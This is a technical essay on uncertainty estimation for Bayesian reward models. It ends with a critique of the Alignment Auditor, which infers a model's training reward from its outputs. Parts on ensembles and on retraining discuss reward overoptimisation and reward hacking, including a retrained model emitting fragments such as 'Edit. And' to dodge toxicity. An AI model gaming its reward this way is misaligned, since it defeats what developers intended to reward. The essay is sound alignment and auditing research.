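*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) represents the posterior by many weight vectors drawn from it. In the Metropolis-Hastings version, described in the course slides from Stanford, each step proposes a small random change to the current weights and computes the ratio of the posterior density at the proposed weights to the density at the current ones. If the ratio is above 1, the chain moves to the proposed weights. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. The integral that makes the posterior hard to calculate cancels out of the ratio. In a long enough run, the visited weights follow the exact posterior, including its full width along null directions.

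The run may have to be very long because the slides change one value at a time, which works badly when two weights are strongly correlated. In the example, if the weight on length stays fixed, the weight on sources can move only about 0.08 before the fit gets worse, although its full posterior standard deviation is 0.71. Even if every step drew exactly from the distribution of one weight given the other, one effectively independent draw would take about 160 passes over both weights. After a million comparisons, it would take about 160,000 passes. A chain that stops too early covers only part of the null direction, so its draws make the posterior look narrower than it is.

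A modeller who knows the null direction can avoid this by also proposing moves along it. Such moves leave the likelihood unchanged, so only the prior limits their size. The slides use a related method to remove the constant that can be added to every reward, centring the rewards after each step.

Every step also requires computing the likelihood of all the comparisons, which means running the network again on every response if the weights inside it can change. According to the slides, which demonstrate the method on 50 responses and 200 comparisons, it takes a lot of computation with the 10,000 to 100,000 or more comparisons found in practice.

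*Pólya-Gamma sampling* works better when the features are fixed. *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Polya-Gamma latent variables* (2012) introduced it for logistic regression, so it also applies to the linear Bradley-Terry model. It adds a random variable ω for each comparison, with a distribution chosen so that

σ(z) = ½ e^(z/2) × (the average of e^(−ωz²/2) over ω).

For a known ω, the exponent is quadratic in z, so the likelihood has a Gaussian shape and the Gaussian prior becomes conjugate. With α = 1, the sampler repeats two steps:

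1. Given θ, draw each ω_i from a Pólya-Gamma distribution with parameters 1 and θ·Δφ_i.
2. Given the ω_i, draw the whole vector θ from a Gaussian with covariance V = (Σ_i ω_i Δφ_i Δφ_iᵀ + I/σ0²)⁻¹ and mean V Σ_i (y_i − ½)Δφ_i.

V has the same form as the Laplace covariance, with ω_i in place of p_i(1 − p_i). In the example, V has the prior's variance along the null direction, so every pass draws a fresh value of the difference from N(0, 2), and the sampler no longer moves slowly in that direction. *Fast Bayesian inference for large occupancy data sets, using the Polya-Gamma scheme* (2021) describes this approach as orders of magnitude more efficient than standard Metropolis-Hastings.

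With 4,096 features and 62,000 comparisons, building V takes about a trillion multiplications per pass, which is feasible on modern hardware. But if training also changes the features, the reward is no longer linear in the unknown weights, and the second step has no Gaussian to draw from.

### Laplace on part of the network

The Laplace approximation needs a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. This matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a network with 7 billion weights, but has about 17 million for a final layer with 4,096 weights. Developers therefore often freeze the earlier layers and apply the approximation only to the final layer. This gives the correct widths in the example if the frozen features include sources and length separately.

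*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a version that leaves out the factors p(1 − p). Updating the matrix with new comparisons then takes less computation. But each comparison adds at least four times as much precision as it should, because p(1 − p) is never above 0.25. In the example, the standard deviation of the sum falls from 0.08 to 0.03, and the standard deviation of the difference stays at 1.41.

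Freezing the features can remove an ambiguity from the posterior, because the posterior then covers only the reward functions that those features can express. Suppose the network has a single feature for effort, equal to sources plus length. The posterior for its weight is justifiably narrow. But an answer with sources has the same effort value as one without sources that is 100 words longer, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, with no epistemic uncertainty.

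Applying the Laplace approximation to *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) allows for some uncertainty about the features. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, and training changes only the thin ones. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable weights instead of 17 million. The matrix of second derivatives for this one adapter still has 17 billion entries, and a network usually has many adapters, so further approximation is necessary.

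Keeping only the diagonal of this matrix takes the least computation. *LR-GLM* (2019), a paper on Bayesian regression with many features, shows that this can underestimate the variance of correlated weights. If two weights have variances a and c and covariance b, inverting only the diagonal gives the first weight a variance of a − b²/c instead of a, which in the example is 0.006 instead of 0.50.

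### Treating the weights as independent

*Variational inference* turns the problem into optimisation. The modeller picks a simple family of distributions and finds the member q closest to the posterior p, usually by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), the average of log q − log p over draws from q. The *mean-field* version assumes that the weights are independent. With Gaussians, it stores only a mean and a variance for each weight, so it can scale to a whole network.

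Suppose the posterior is Gaussian with precision matrix Λ, and let q have the same mean and variances ψ_1, ψ_2 and so on. Then

KL(q‖p) = ½ Σ_j (Λ_jj ψ_j − log ψ_j) + terms that do not depend on the variances.

The off-diagonal entries of Λ drop out because q has no covariances to multiply them by. Setting the derivative for each ψ_j to zero gives

ψ_j = 1/Λ_jj.

Each variance in the best factorised Gaussian is the reciprocal of the corresponding diagonal entry of the posterior's precision matrix, as in the diagonal Laplace approximation. Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that these variances are never larger than the true ones, and that at least one is smaller whenever the weights are correlated.

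Mean-field inference underestimates the variance of weight j because it uses 1/Λ_jj, which is the variance when all the other weights are known. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses this fact in its proof. The full variance also includes how much the weight's expected value changes as the other weights vary. Along a null direction, this omitted part is nearly all of the variance.

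In the example, each diagonal entry of Λ is 321/2 + 1, or about 162, so the reported standard deviation of each weight is 1/√162, or 0.08. The true value is 0.71. The reported standard deviation of the difference between the weights is 0.11 instead of 1.41. For a choice between an answer with sources and one that is 100 words longer without them, the 95% interval for the chance of choosing the answer with sources shrinks from 6%–94% to 45%–55%. People therefore appear to be almost indifferent, although nobody has asked them to make this choice. With a million comparisons of the original kind, the reported standard deviation per weight falls to 0.0025.

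Choosing different variances does not solve the problem. If two weights are independent, their sum and their difference have the same variance, so no factorised posterior can describe a known sum and an unknown difference. The table compares three choices.

| Posterior after 1,000 comparisons | Standard deviation of each weight | Of the sum | Of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 0.71 | 0.08 | 1.41 |
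| Factorised, minimising KL(q‖p) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Factorised, with the correct entropy | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Factorised, with the correct variance for each weight | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This illustrates a general result from *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that a factorised Gaussian can't match the variances, the diagonal precisions and the entropy at once when the weights are correlated.

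The log-determinant is a poor check for this error. The mean-field approximation makes it too low as well, at −10.2 instead of −5.8 in the example. *Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace* (2025) derives this from Hadamard's inequality, by which the determinant of a covariance or precision matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries. But Margossian and Saul show that the log-determinant's error per weight can be tiny even when every variance is badly wrong. If 4,096 weights all have correlations of 0.9 with one another, each reported variance is about a tenth of the true one, while the entropy is too low by less than 0.002 bits per weight.

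Real posteriors are not exactly Gaussian. In Margossian and Saul's tests on non-Gaussian models, the approximation shrank the variances on average, but not every one. The result also depends on the coordinates. In the example, treating the sum and difference of the two weights as independent, instead of the weights themselves, gives the correct widths. For a linear reward, the eigenvectors of the information matrix provide such coordinates, but finding them requires the full matrix that mean-field inference was meant to avoid.

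### Using the approximation as the next prior

The error persists when a developer stores the mean-field posterior and uses it as the prior for the next batch. Suppose ten new comparisons each pair an answer that cites sources with one that is 100 words longer and cites none, and people choose the answer with sources nine times.

The estimated difference between the weights moves from 0 to 1.54, an 82% chance of choosing the sources, when the update starts from the full posterior, but only to 0.05, a 51% chance, when it starts from the mean-field posterior. Used as a prior, the mean-field posterior has a precision of about 81 for the difference. That is as much as 320 evenly split comparisons of the new kind would provide, though nobody made those comparisons. Even if people chose the sources 90 times in 100, the estimate from the mean-field posterior would reach only 59%, compared with 89%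 from the full posterior.

A developer who chose new pairs by their expected information might never collect these comparisons, because the next one has an expected information of about 0.002 bits under the mean-field posterior, compared with 0.22 bits under the full posterior. Keeping all the old comparisons and refitting doesn't help if the refit is also mean-field, because its variances again come from the diagonal of the precision matrix.

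### Ensembles as approximate posteriors

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds. Developers treat the spread of its members' scores as the posterior's width. Training K full models takes K times as much compute as training one, so in many ensembles the members share a network and differ only in their final layers or adapters.

With linear rewards, ensemble members that have the same squared penalty and train to convergence on the same comparisons all reach the posterior's single peak, whatever their seeds, so the ensemble has no spread. Without the penalty, gradient ascent changes the weights only along the feature differences. Each member therefore keeps its starting value along a null direction, where the distribution of starting weights acts as the prior. If the starting weights come from N(0, I), the difference between the weights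 on sources and length has the correct standard deviation of 1.41. If they come from a distribution a hundred times narrower, the standard deviation is 0.014.

The *RewardUQ* ensembles use a penalty that pulls each member towards its own starting weights, which preserves their diversity. In the linear case, if the starting weights are drawn from the prior and the penalty's strength matches it, the ensemble keeps the correct width along null directions. However, its standard deviation for the sum is much too small, 0.004 instead of 0.08, because every member is trained on the same choices. Training each member on a different random resample of the comparisons restores the missing variation.

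Shared features can make the members agree even where the data contain no information. Suppose the pretrained network encodes sources ten times as strongly as length, so every feature difference in the data is (10, 1) instead of (1, 1). Members whose weights start near zero move along (10, 1), and about 99% of the reward gap then comes from sources. They all give an answer with sources and 100 fewer words about an 80% chance of being preferred. This agreement comes from the scale of the shared features, because the comparisons would fit equally well if the whole reward gap came from length.

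### Early tests of reward model ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared single reward models with ensembles by optimising against each and judging the results with a separate "gold" reward model. They combined the ensemble's scores by averaging them, by penalising disagreement between members, or by taking the lowest score. The last two rules are more conservative, and neither led to *overoptimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, when the researchers generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one. With reinforcement learning, avoiding overoptimisation also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

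Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* to examine where the diversity among ensemble members comes from. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times. This produced 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group of 25, the models performed almost equally well on held-out data. For summaries, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

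The models disagreed more on outputs selected by optimisation. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run also rated its choice highly, but models from other runs rated it significantly lower. Two models from different runs chose different best answers from 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summarisation and dialogue. Increasing the model size did not close the gap. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses much of the disagreement between models from different pretraining runs.

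Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better, but their members still shared errors. Models tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those tuned for summary quality became too verbose, because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits. All the members had learned from the same kind of preference data, and changing the pretraining seed does not separate features that always occur together in those data.

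Each ensemble member's scores for a prompt can include a different constant, which makes the median or minimum across members meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero.

About six months later, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with three linear heads on one shared network. Both ensembles reached similar gold rewards, but the shared version needed one epoch of training instead of three. This is good evidence that an ensemble that needs less training can work as well in optimisation. It doesn't establish whether either ensemble's spread matches the posterior's, since both could miss the same null directions.

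### What the 2026 methods test

The *RewardUQ* comparison covers four methods:

- 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen network
- 8 rank-16 adapters
- the Laplace approximation on a final layer
- *Monte Carlo dropout*, which reruns a model with 20 random masks over its features

The base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the researchers used adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion. They tuned each method on about 62,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, repeated the training on two other datasets, and evaluated the methods on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs.

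The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. Laplace scored highest in most settings but trailed the small heads on UltraFeedback, and both improved greatly when the frozen network had already been trained as a reward model. For the two base models examined in detail, the average calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, was below 0.1 for the predictions and below 0.01 for the confidence bounds.

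These tests can miss the mean-field error. The calibration measure includes every pair twice, once in each order. If a model predicts 50% for a pair, both copies fall into the same group, one as a win and the other as a loss, so the prediction looks perfectly calibrated whatever people prefer. The mean-field posterior's narrow interval around 50% for sources against length would therefore pass, and so would the full posterior's wide interval.

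The confidence score counts a prediction as confident when the separate intervals for the two rewards do not overlap. Uncertainty about a constant shared by both rewards can make the intervals overlap by widening them, even though it doesn't affect the choice. The ensembles reduce this uncertainty with the penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues, but the Laplace method has no such penalty.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the prior as well as the approximation. Its reward is a weighted sum of factors, where the factor values describe the response, the weights are global, and both are non-negative. Gamma priors encourage most of these values and weights to be near zero, and variational inference approximates the posterior with independent Weibull distributions. With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter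 Gemma model, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out pairs from the same source and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. On a test set where the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

Their experiments test accuracy and robustness, but not calibration or whether the approximate posterior captures the ambiguity. We can see the likely effect on the ambiguity if we treat sources and length as two fixed factors. The two weights cannot be negative and must add up to about 1.39, so their difference lies between −1.39 and 1.39. A strongly sparse Gamma prior favours the two ends of this range, where one factor has nearly all the weight. Independent distributions over the weights cannot represent that either one may be large but not both, so the fitted approximation must settle on one end or blur the two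 together. A low weight on length may be correct, as it was on that test set, but the confounded comparisons do not establish it.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the posterior on the probability of a choice instead of on the reward weights. Their model takes a few example comparisons and a new pair of responses, and outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that one response is preferred. The training loss combines the fit to the observed choice with λ/N times the Beta distribution's divergence from a uniform distribution, where N is the number of examples.

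If people choose the first response a fraction p of the time, the distribution that minimises the average loss is Beta(1 + pN/λ, 1 + (1 − p)N/λ). Hong and colleagues prove the case p = 1. The two parameters add up to 2 + N/λ, and this total determines how concentrated the distribution is around its mean. With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the total is 82, so a distribution centred on 50% has a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. The total is the same whether the examples vary sources and length separately or always together. A trained network may not reach this optimum, but the loss does not favour a wider distribution when the examples are confounded.

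Accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. Hong and colleagues also report a calibration error, which fell from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64. To measure it, they reversed a fraction of the example choices and checked whether the model reversed its decisions on the same fraction of new pairs. A model that treated 30% reversed examples as noise around one fixed preference would reverse none of its decisions, so it would score badly. The test therefore measures how well the model follows a mixture of preferences and does not check the width of the Beta distribution.

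None of these three papers tests whether a method recovers a known ambiguity. A direct test would simulate choices in which two features always change together, then compare the posterior width the method reports along the null direction with the width of the exact posterior.

| Method | What it captures | How it fails on null directions |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | The exact posterior, in a long enough run | Short runs cover only part of the direction, so it looks too narrow |
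| Pólya-Gamma sampling | The exact posterior for fixed features | Misses ambiguities that the features cannot express |
| Laplace on the last layer | Full covariance of the final weights | Misses ambiguities that the features cannot express |
| Laplace on adapters | Some uncertainty about the features | Becomes far too narrow if only the diagonal is kept |
| Mean-field variational inference | The means, and each weight's variance given all the others | Reports 0.08 instead of 0.71, and narrows further with more data of the same kind |
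| Ensemble with shared pretraining | Differences due to seeds, and to resampling if used | The width depends on the starting weights, and shared features can make all members agree |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | Some differences in learned features as well | Members can still share errors from the same preference data |
| Beta distribution from example comparisons | A predicted choice probability that adapts to the examples | At the optimum, its concentration depends on the number of examples and not on what they vary |

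## An audit of language models by Bayesian reward inference

The examples so far used people's choices, but auditors can apply the same inference to a language model's outputs to find out what its training rewarded. They pair outputs from before and after the training, treat the later one as preferred, and infer a reward function that would explain these preferences. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of a reward function from behaviour. The method could help when a developer does not disclose the training reward, or when the training had effects that nobody intended.

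Bou and colleagues built such an audit, the Alignment Auditor, from a Gaussian prior, a Bradley-Terry likelihood and a mean-field posterior. They released it in October 2025 and later revised it. They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026.

### Earlier attempts

Several of the same researchers had already tried this without inferring a posterior. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They fitted a linear reward that scored the tuned model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones by a margin. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. Training the smaller model on its inferred reward cut the share of toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.2%, while training it on the original reward cut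 the share to 6.7%. In the larger model, neither reward changed the share much.

To examine the ambiguity, they saved the 70-million-parameter model's inferred reward after each of 60 passes over the data. Eight of the saved versions classified about equally well but gave sentences very different scores. Some gave high positive scores to non-toxic sentences, while others gave strongly negative scores to toxic ones. Some of this variation may be harmless, because some versions may differ mainly by a constant added to every score. All eight versions came from one training run, so they do not show how widely rewards that fit the same data can differ.

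*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayesian inference to train models instead of auditing them. Its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward after every token (a word or part of a word), while also learning the value of each possible next token. Starting from GPT-2, the network ranked 72.4% of pairs correctly on a helpfulness dataset, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

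The reward is still ambiguous, although Cai and colleagues argue that their method models the true reward of each response, whereas Bradley-Terry models only differences. Adding the same number to the values of all possible next tokens does not change the model's behaviour, even if that number depends on the text so far. It changes the reward only by potential shaping, so the choice between such rewards depends on the prior and the other training terms. Cai and colleagues test accuracy and the quality of the trained models, but not the standard deviations.

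*Learning from Failures* (2025) gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin, and presents this as a way to reduce non-identifiability. This weighting can make better use of informative pairs, but it cannot reduce non-identifiability along a null direction.

### How the audit works

Bou and colleagues tested the audit on models whose training reward they knew. They started with six small models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters, and later added Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model with reinforcement learning to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 naturally occurring text excerpts. The original and tuned models each continued a prompt with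 about 20 tokens, and the two continuations formed one pair.

In the first stage of the audit, Bou and colleagues inferred a posterior over linear reward functions. The features are the language model's internal states, averaged over the text, rescaled to comparable spreads and then frozen. The researchers split the pairs into five equal batches and used the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next.

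In the second stage, Bou and colleagues checked how far to trust the result. They tracked the log-determinant of the posterior covariance and the epistemic uncertainty from round to round. They also inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts to see whether the uncertainty rose.

The third stage retrains the original model using the posterior mean as the reward. The audit counts as a success if the retrained model improves in the same way as a model trained on the toxicity classifier. This is a more demanding test than accuracy on held-out pairs, because training can exploit reward errors that rarely matter in ordinary outputs.

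### What the pairs estimate

This audit treats the tuned model's output as preferred in every comparison, without anyone judging the two outputs, even when the tuned model's is more toxic than the original model's. The reward is therefore fitted to predict which model wrote each output.

For a given prompt, let π_E(o) be the probability that the tuned model produces output o, and let π_B(o) be the probability for the original model. Suppose an auditor sees two outputs, a and b, without labels. Either the tuned model wrote a and the original wrote b, or the reverse. The probability of the first case is

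P(tuned model wrote a) = π_E(a)π_B(b) / (π_E(a)π_B(b) + π_E(b)π_B(a)).

Write w(o) = π_E(o)/π_B(o) for the ratio of the two probabilities. Dividing top and bottom by π_B(a)π_B(b) gives

P(tuned model wrote a) = w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)) = σ(log w(a) − log w(b)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log w(o) as the reward and α = 1. If the reward can take any form, a fit to unlimited pairs recovers the log-ratio log w(o), up to a constant for each prompt. The formula follows here from how the auditor makes the pairs, whereas for human choices it is an assumption about how people make errors.

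The result is a special case of *noise contrastive estimation*, which learns a distribution by distinguishing its samples from those of another distribution, called noise. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) proves that ranking one real sample above any fixed number of noise samples recovers the real distribution, if the model is flexible enough to represent it. The audit uses one noise sample per prompt, the original model's output. *MINIMALIST* (2021) describes the same objective as a way to estimate a density ratio. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) lets the noise depend on the context, as the original model's output depends on the prompt.

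### When the log-ratio is the training reward

Let R be the training reward and τ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ_o π(o) [R(o) − τ log(π(o)/π_B(o))].

Define π*(o) = π_B(o) e^(R(o)/τ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*).

The divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible model. Taking logarithms gives

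log(π*(o)/π_B(o)) = R(o)/τ − log Z.

If training reaches this optimum, the log-ratio is the training reward divided by τ, minus a constant for each prompt. Otherwise, the log-ratio also includes the effects of any other changes made during training.

Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations, one rude, one lively and one bland. The original model produces them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. The training reward is 0 for the rude continuation and 1 for the other two, and τ is 0.5.

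| Continuation | Original model | Optimal tuned model | Log-ratio | Tuned model that drifted | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 20% | 3% | −1.81 | 5% | −1.39 |
| Lively | 50% | 60% | 0.19 | 25% | −0.69 |
| Bland | 30% | 36% | 0.19 | 70% | 0.85 |

At the optimum, the lively and bland continuations have the same log-ratio, and the rude one's is lower by 2, the reward gap (1) divided by τ. The second tuned model also became less rude, but it drifted towards bland text. Its log-ratio is 1.54 higher for the bland continuation than for the lively one, although the training reward scored them equally. An auditor who read these log-ratios as the developer's reward would wrongly conclude that the developer had rewarded blandness.

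Real training is unlikely to reach the optimum exactly. Bou and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that limits the size of each update, and adjusted it to keep the divergence near a target, so a single τ may not describe the whole run. They also sampled outputs with a common method that excludes unlikely tokens, so the pairs came from slightly different distributions from those the training objective describes. They report that the smallest Pythia model may have moved too far from its original, and that they checked its outputs by eye for coherence.

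The audit's reward is also linear in frozen features, so it can at most find the linear function that best predicts which model wrote each output. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive for complex behaviour and that weak features can hide what the training changed. They suggest richer reward families and priors that favour a few important features.

### Accuracy and calibration

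The table gives the results for the two Llama models. The helpfulness test used models trained with a reward model for helpful answers, instead of the toxicity classifier. The "single-text" score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen desirable output gets a higher inferred reward than a randomly chosen undesirable one.

| Task and model | Pairs ranked correctly | Single-text AUROC | Log-determinant |
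|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1B, one round | 76.0% | 0.80 | −196 |
| Toxicity, 1B, five rounds | 75.2% | 0.83 | −897 |
| Toxicity, 8B | 77.3% | 0.92 | −1,285 |
| Helpfulness, 1B | 72.5% | 0.70 | −778 |
| Helpfulness, 8B | 72.9% | 0.70 | −1,184 |

The single-text scores are good evidence that the inferred reward tracks toxicity, especially in the larger model. The audit inferred the reward without using the classifier's scores and only from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, yet the reward ranked outputs for different prompts fairly well. The helpfulness results are weaker but clearly better than chance, and using the larger model improved them little.

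The pairwise accuracy is harder to interpret because even a perfect reward cannot tell the two models apart every time. Suppose the only difference were the share of toxic outputs, t_B for the original model and t_E for the tuned one, and the auditor guessed whenever both outputs were toxic or both were not. The accuracy would be

½ + (t_B − t_E)/2.

On the prompts most likely to produce toxic text, Bou and colleagues found that 12% to 26% of the original models' outputs were toxic. After tuning, the rate was at most 2% for most models. With rates of 26% and 2%, a reward that only separated toxic from non-toxic text, and guessed when both outputs or neither were toxic, would identify the tuned model's output in only 62% of pairs. An accuracy of 75% suggests that the reward also depends on finer differences in toxicity or on other changes in the text, such as blandness, unless Bou and colleagues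 selected pairs in which the original output was toxic. Higher accuracy could mean that the audit recovered the training reward better, or just that the training had more side effects.

A different problem is that the pairwise calibration scores are too low to be consistent with the error rates. Bou and colleagues report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. When a model ranks a pair wrongly, it gives the actual outcome a probability of at most 50%, so the squared difference for that pair is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs ranked wrongly, the score must be at least 0.062, but the reported score for the 1B model after five rounds is 0.053. The pairwise scores in the other four rows of the table are also below their minimums.

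The likely cause is *Platt scaling*, which Bou and colleagues used to correct the probabilities by refitting them with a new slope and an added constant. The constant can change which pairs fall above 50%, and a Bradley-Terry model has no such constant. If the tuned model's output always comes first, a large enough constant makes every prediction correct without any information about the texts. The good pairwise calibration may therefore come partly from the order of the outputs.

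The pairwise predictions also became very confident. Their median entropy fell from about 0.2 in the first round to nearly zero by the third, so the model gave one output almost no chance in at least half the pairs. An accuracy of 75% would be consistent with such confidence only if the model were right in nearly all of those pairs and in only about half of the rest.

### One round against five

The largest difference in the results is in the log-determinant, which is −196 after one round and −897 after five. Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability", even though accuracy hardly changed. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in one batch or five. If both versions used all the pairs, the gap would have to come from the approximation. If the single-round version used only one batch, most of the gap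 would come from its having a fifth of the data.

A rough calculation supports the second explanation. The internal states of Llama-3.2-1B contain 2,048 numbers, so a log-determinant of −196 is about −0.096 per feature. Assume a prior variance of 1, since the paper does not give the value. The average precision per weight is then e^0.096, or 1.10, of which the pairs added 0.10. Five such batches would add 0.50, and the log-determinant would be

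−2,048 × log(1.50) ≈ −830,

which is close to the reported −897.

Other evidence is mixed. Bou and colleagues treat single-round inference and the first of the five rounds as the same thing when they describe the retraining. But they also report that accuracy rose over the five rounds, while their table shows the single-round version as slightly more accurate than the five-round one. That would be odd if the single-round version had used only a fifth of the pairs.

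The approximation could also produce part of the gap, because a pair adds less precision when the model already predicts it confidently. Sequential updating adds the early pairs' precision while the model is still uncertain and keeps it after the model has become confident. A single fit to all the pairs would get less precision from those same early pairs. Running the single-round version on all five batches at once would distinguish the two explanations.

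In either case, much of the ambiguity remains at a log-determinant of −897. With a prior variance of 1, the typical weight still has 80% of its prior standard deviation, and the true figure is probably higher because the mean-field approximation tends to underestimate these standard deviations. Much of the remaining uncertainty may lie along directions that don't affect predictions, but the log-determinant can't show whether it does. Epistemic uncertainty on single texts, which fell from 0.127 with one round to 0.068 with five, is a more relevant measure, though the mean-field error affects it too.

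Bou and colleagues also propose to treat a widening posterior as a sign of conflicting evidence or a misspecified reward. This cannot work, because new pairs can only add precision, as they do under the Laplace approximation. If one batch of pairs completely contradicted the previous one, the posterior mean would move, but the reported width would still shrink. A widening posterior would only mean that the optimisation had not finished.

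### Larger models and more features

The log-determinant falls from −897 for the 1B model to −1,285 for the 8B model, which the paper interprets as a sign that rewards become more identifiable as models grow. But the log-determinant is a sum over features, and the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B contain 4,096 numbers, twice as many as the 1B model's. If the audit used one feature for each number, the log-determinant per feature is about −0.44 for the 1B model and −0.31 for the 8B model.

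| Model and task | Log-determinant | Features | Log-determinant per feature | Remaining standard deviation per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, toxicity | −897 | 2,048 | −0.44 | 80% |
| 8B, toxicity | −1,285 | 4,096 | −0.31 | 85% |
| 1B, helpfulness | −778 | 2,048 | −0.38 | 83% |
| 8B, helpfulness | −1,184 | 4,096 | −0.29 | 87% |

The last column again assumes a prior variance of 1. The posterior is wider per feature for the larger model on both tasks. If it had narrowed as much per feature as the smaller model's, the larger model's log-determinant for toxicity would have been about −1,790.

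This does not show that the larger model's reward is less identifiable, because the two models have different features and a weight in one has no counterpart in the other. But both models can score the same pairs of texts, so an auditor could compare how uncertain each posterior is about the reward gap within each pair, relative to the typical size of those gaps. The increase in single-text AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 is better evidence for the larger model, but it measures accuracy, not the width of the posterior.

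### Uncertainty and distance from the training data

Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of an output's inferred reward and the output's *Mahalanobis distance* from the training data. This distance accounts for how much each feature usually varies and how the features vary together. They concluded that the audit reliably recognises unfamiliar inputs.

For a linear reward with a mean-field posterior, the variance of the reward is

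Var[R(o)] = Σ_j σ_j² φ_j(o)²,

where σ_j² is the posterior variance of weight j. Before any pairs arrive, every σ_j² equals σ0², so the variance is σ0² times the sum of the squared features. Because the features have an average of zero in the training data, that sum is the squared distance from the data's centre. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal spreads, it is also the squared Mahalanobis distance. The correlation would then be exactly 1 without a single comparison.

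Training lowers the correlation only if it narrows some weights much more than others. For independent features with the same distribution, the correlation between the reward variance and the squared distance is

1/√(1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of the σ_j² divided by their mean. A correlation of 0.989 corresponds to c = 0.15, so the posterior variances could differ from one another by about 15% and still produce the reported figure. Features in a real language model are correlated, which makes the relationship looser if the distance takes those correlations into account. Even so, most of the agreement probably comes from the formula and not from anything that the audit learned about the reward.

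The same reasoning applies to the test with inserted keywords. Bou and colleagues used three signals to try to distinguish outputs for the altered prompts from ordinary ones, with 20%, 30% or 50% of the outputs altered. The table gives each signal's AUROC.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of toxicity from the classifier | 0.55–0.58 |
| Average inferred reward | 0.63–0.71 |
| Variance of the inferred reward | 0.86–0.88 |

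The variance is clearly the best of the three, but a toxicity classifier is easy to outperform here because there is no reason to expect it to respond to irrelevant keywords. The variance follows the distance from the training data so closely that the distance alone would probably do about as well, and it needs no reward model. Comparing the variance with the distance would show what the posterior adds.

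Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful because the inferred reward is least reliable on them, but it does not show that the audit can find a shortcut the reward relies on. If the tuned model's outputs in the training pairs were usually blander, the pairs would narrow the posterior along blandness, and the reward variance would give no special warning about it.

### Retraining with the inferred reward

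When Bou and colleagues retrained the 1B Llama model with the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. With rewards from the second round onwards, the outputs were fluent and mostly on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier. The toxicity curves are averages over five runs, but the paper prints example outputs for only two prompts, and one of the round-four outputs still contains a swear word.

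This is the paper's most useful result in practice. If the first round is the same as the single-round version in the table, two rewards with nearly equal accuracy gave very different results when a model optimised them, and an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

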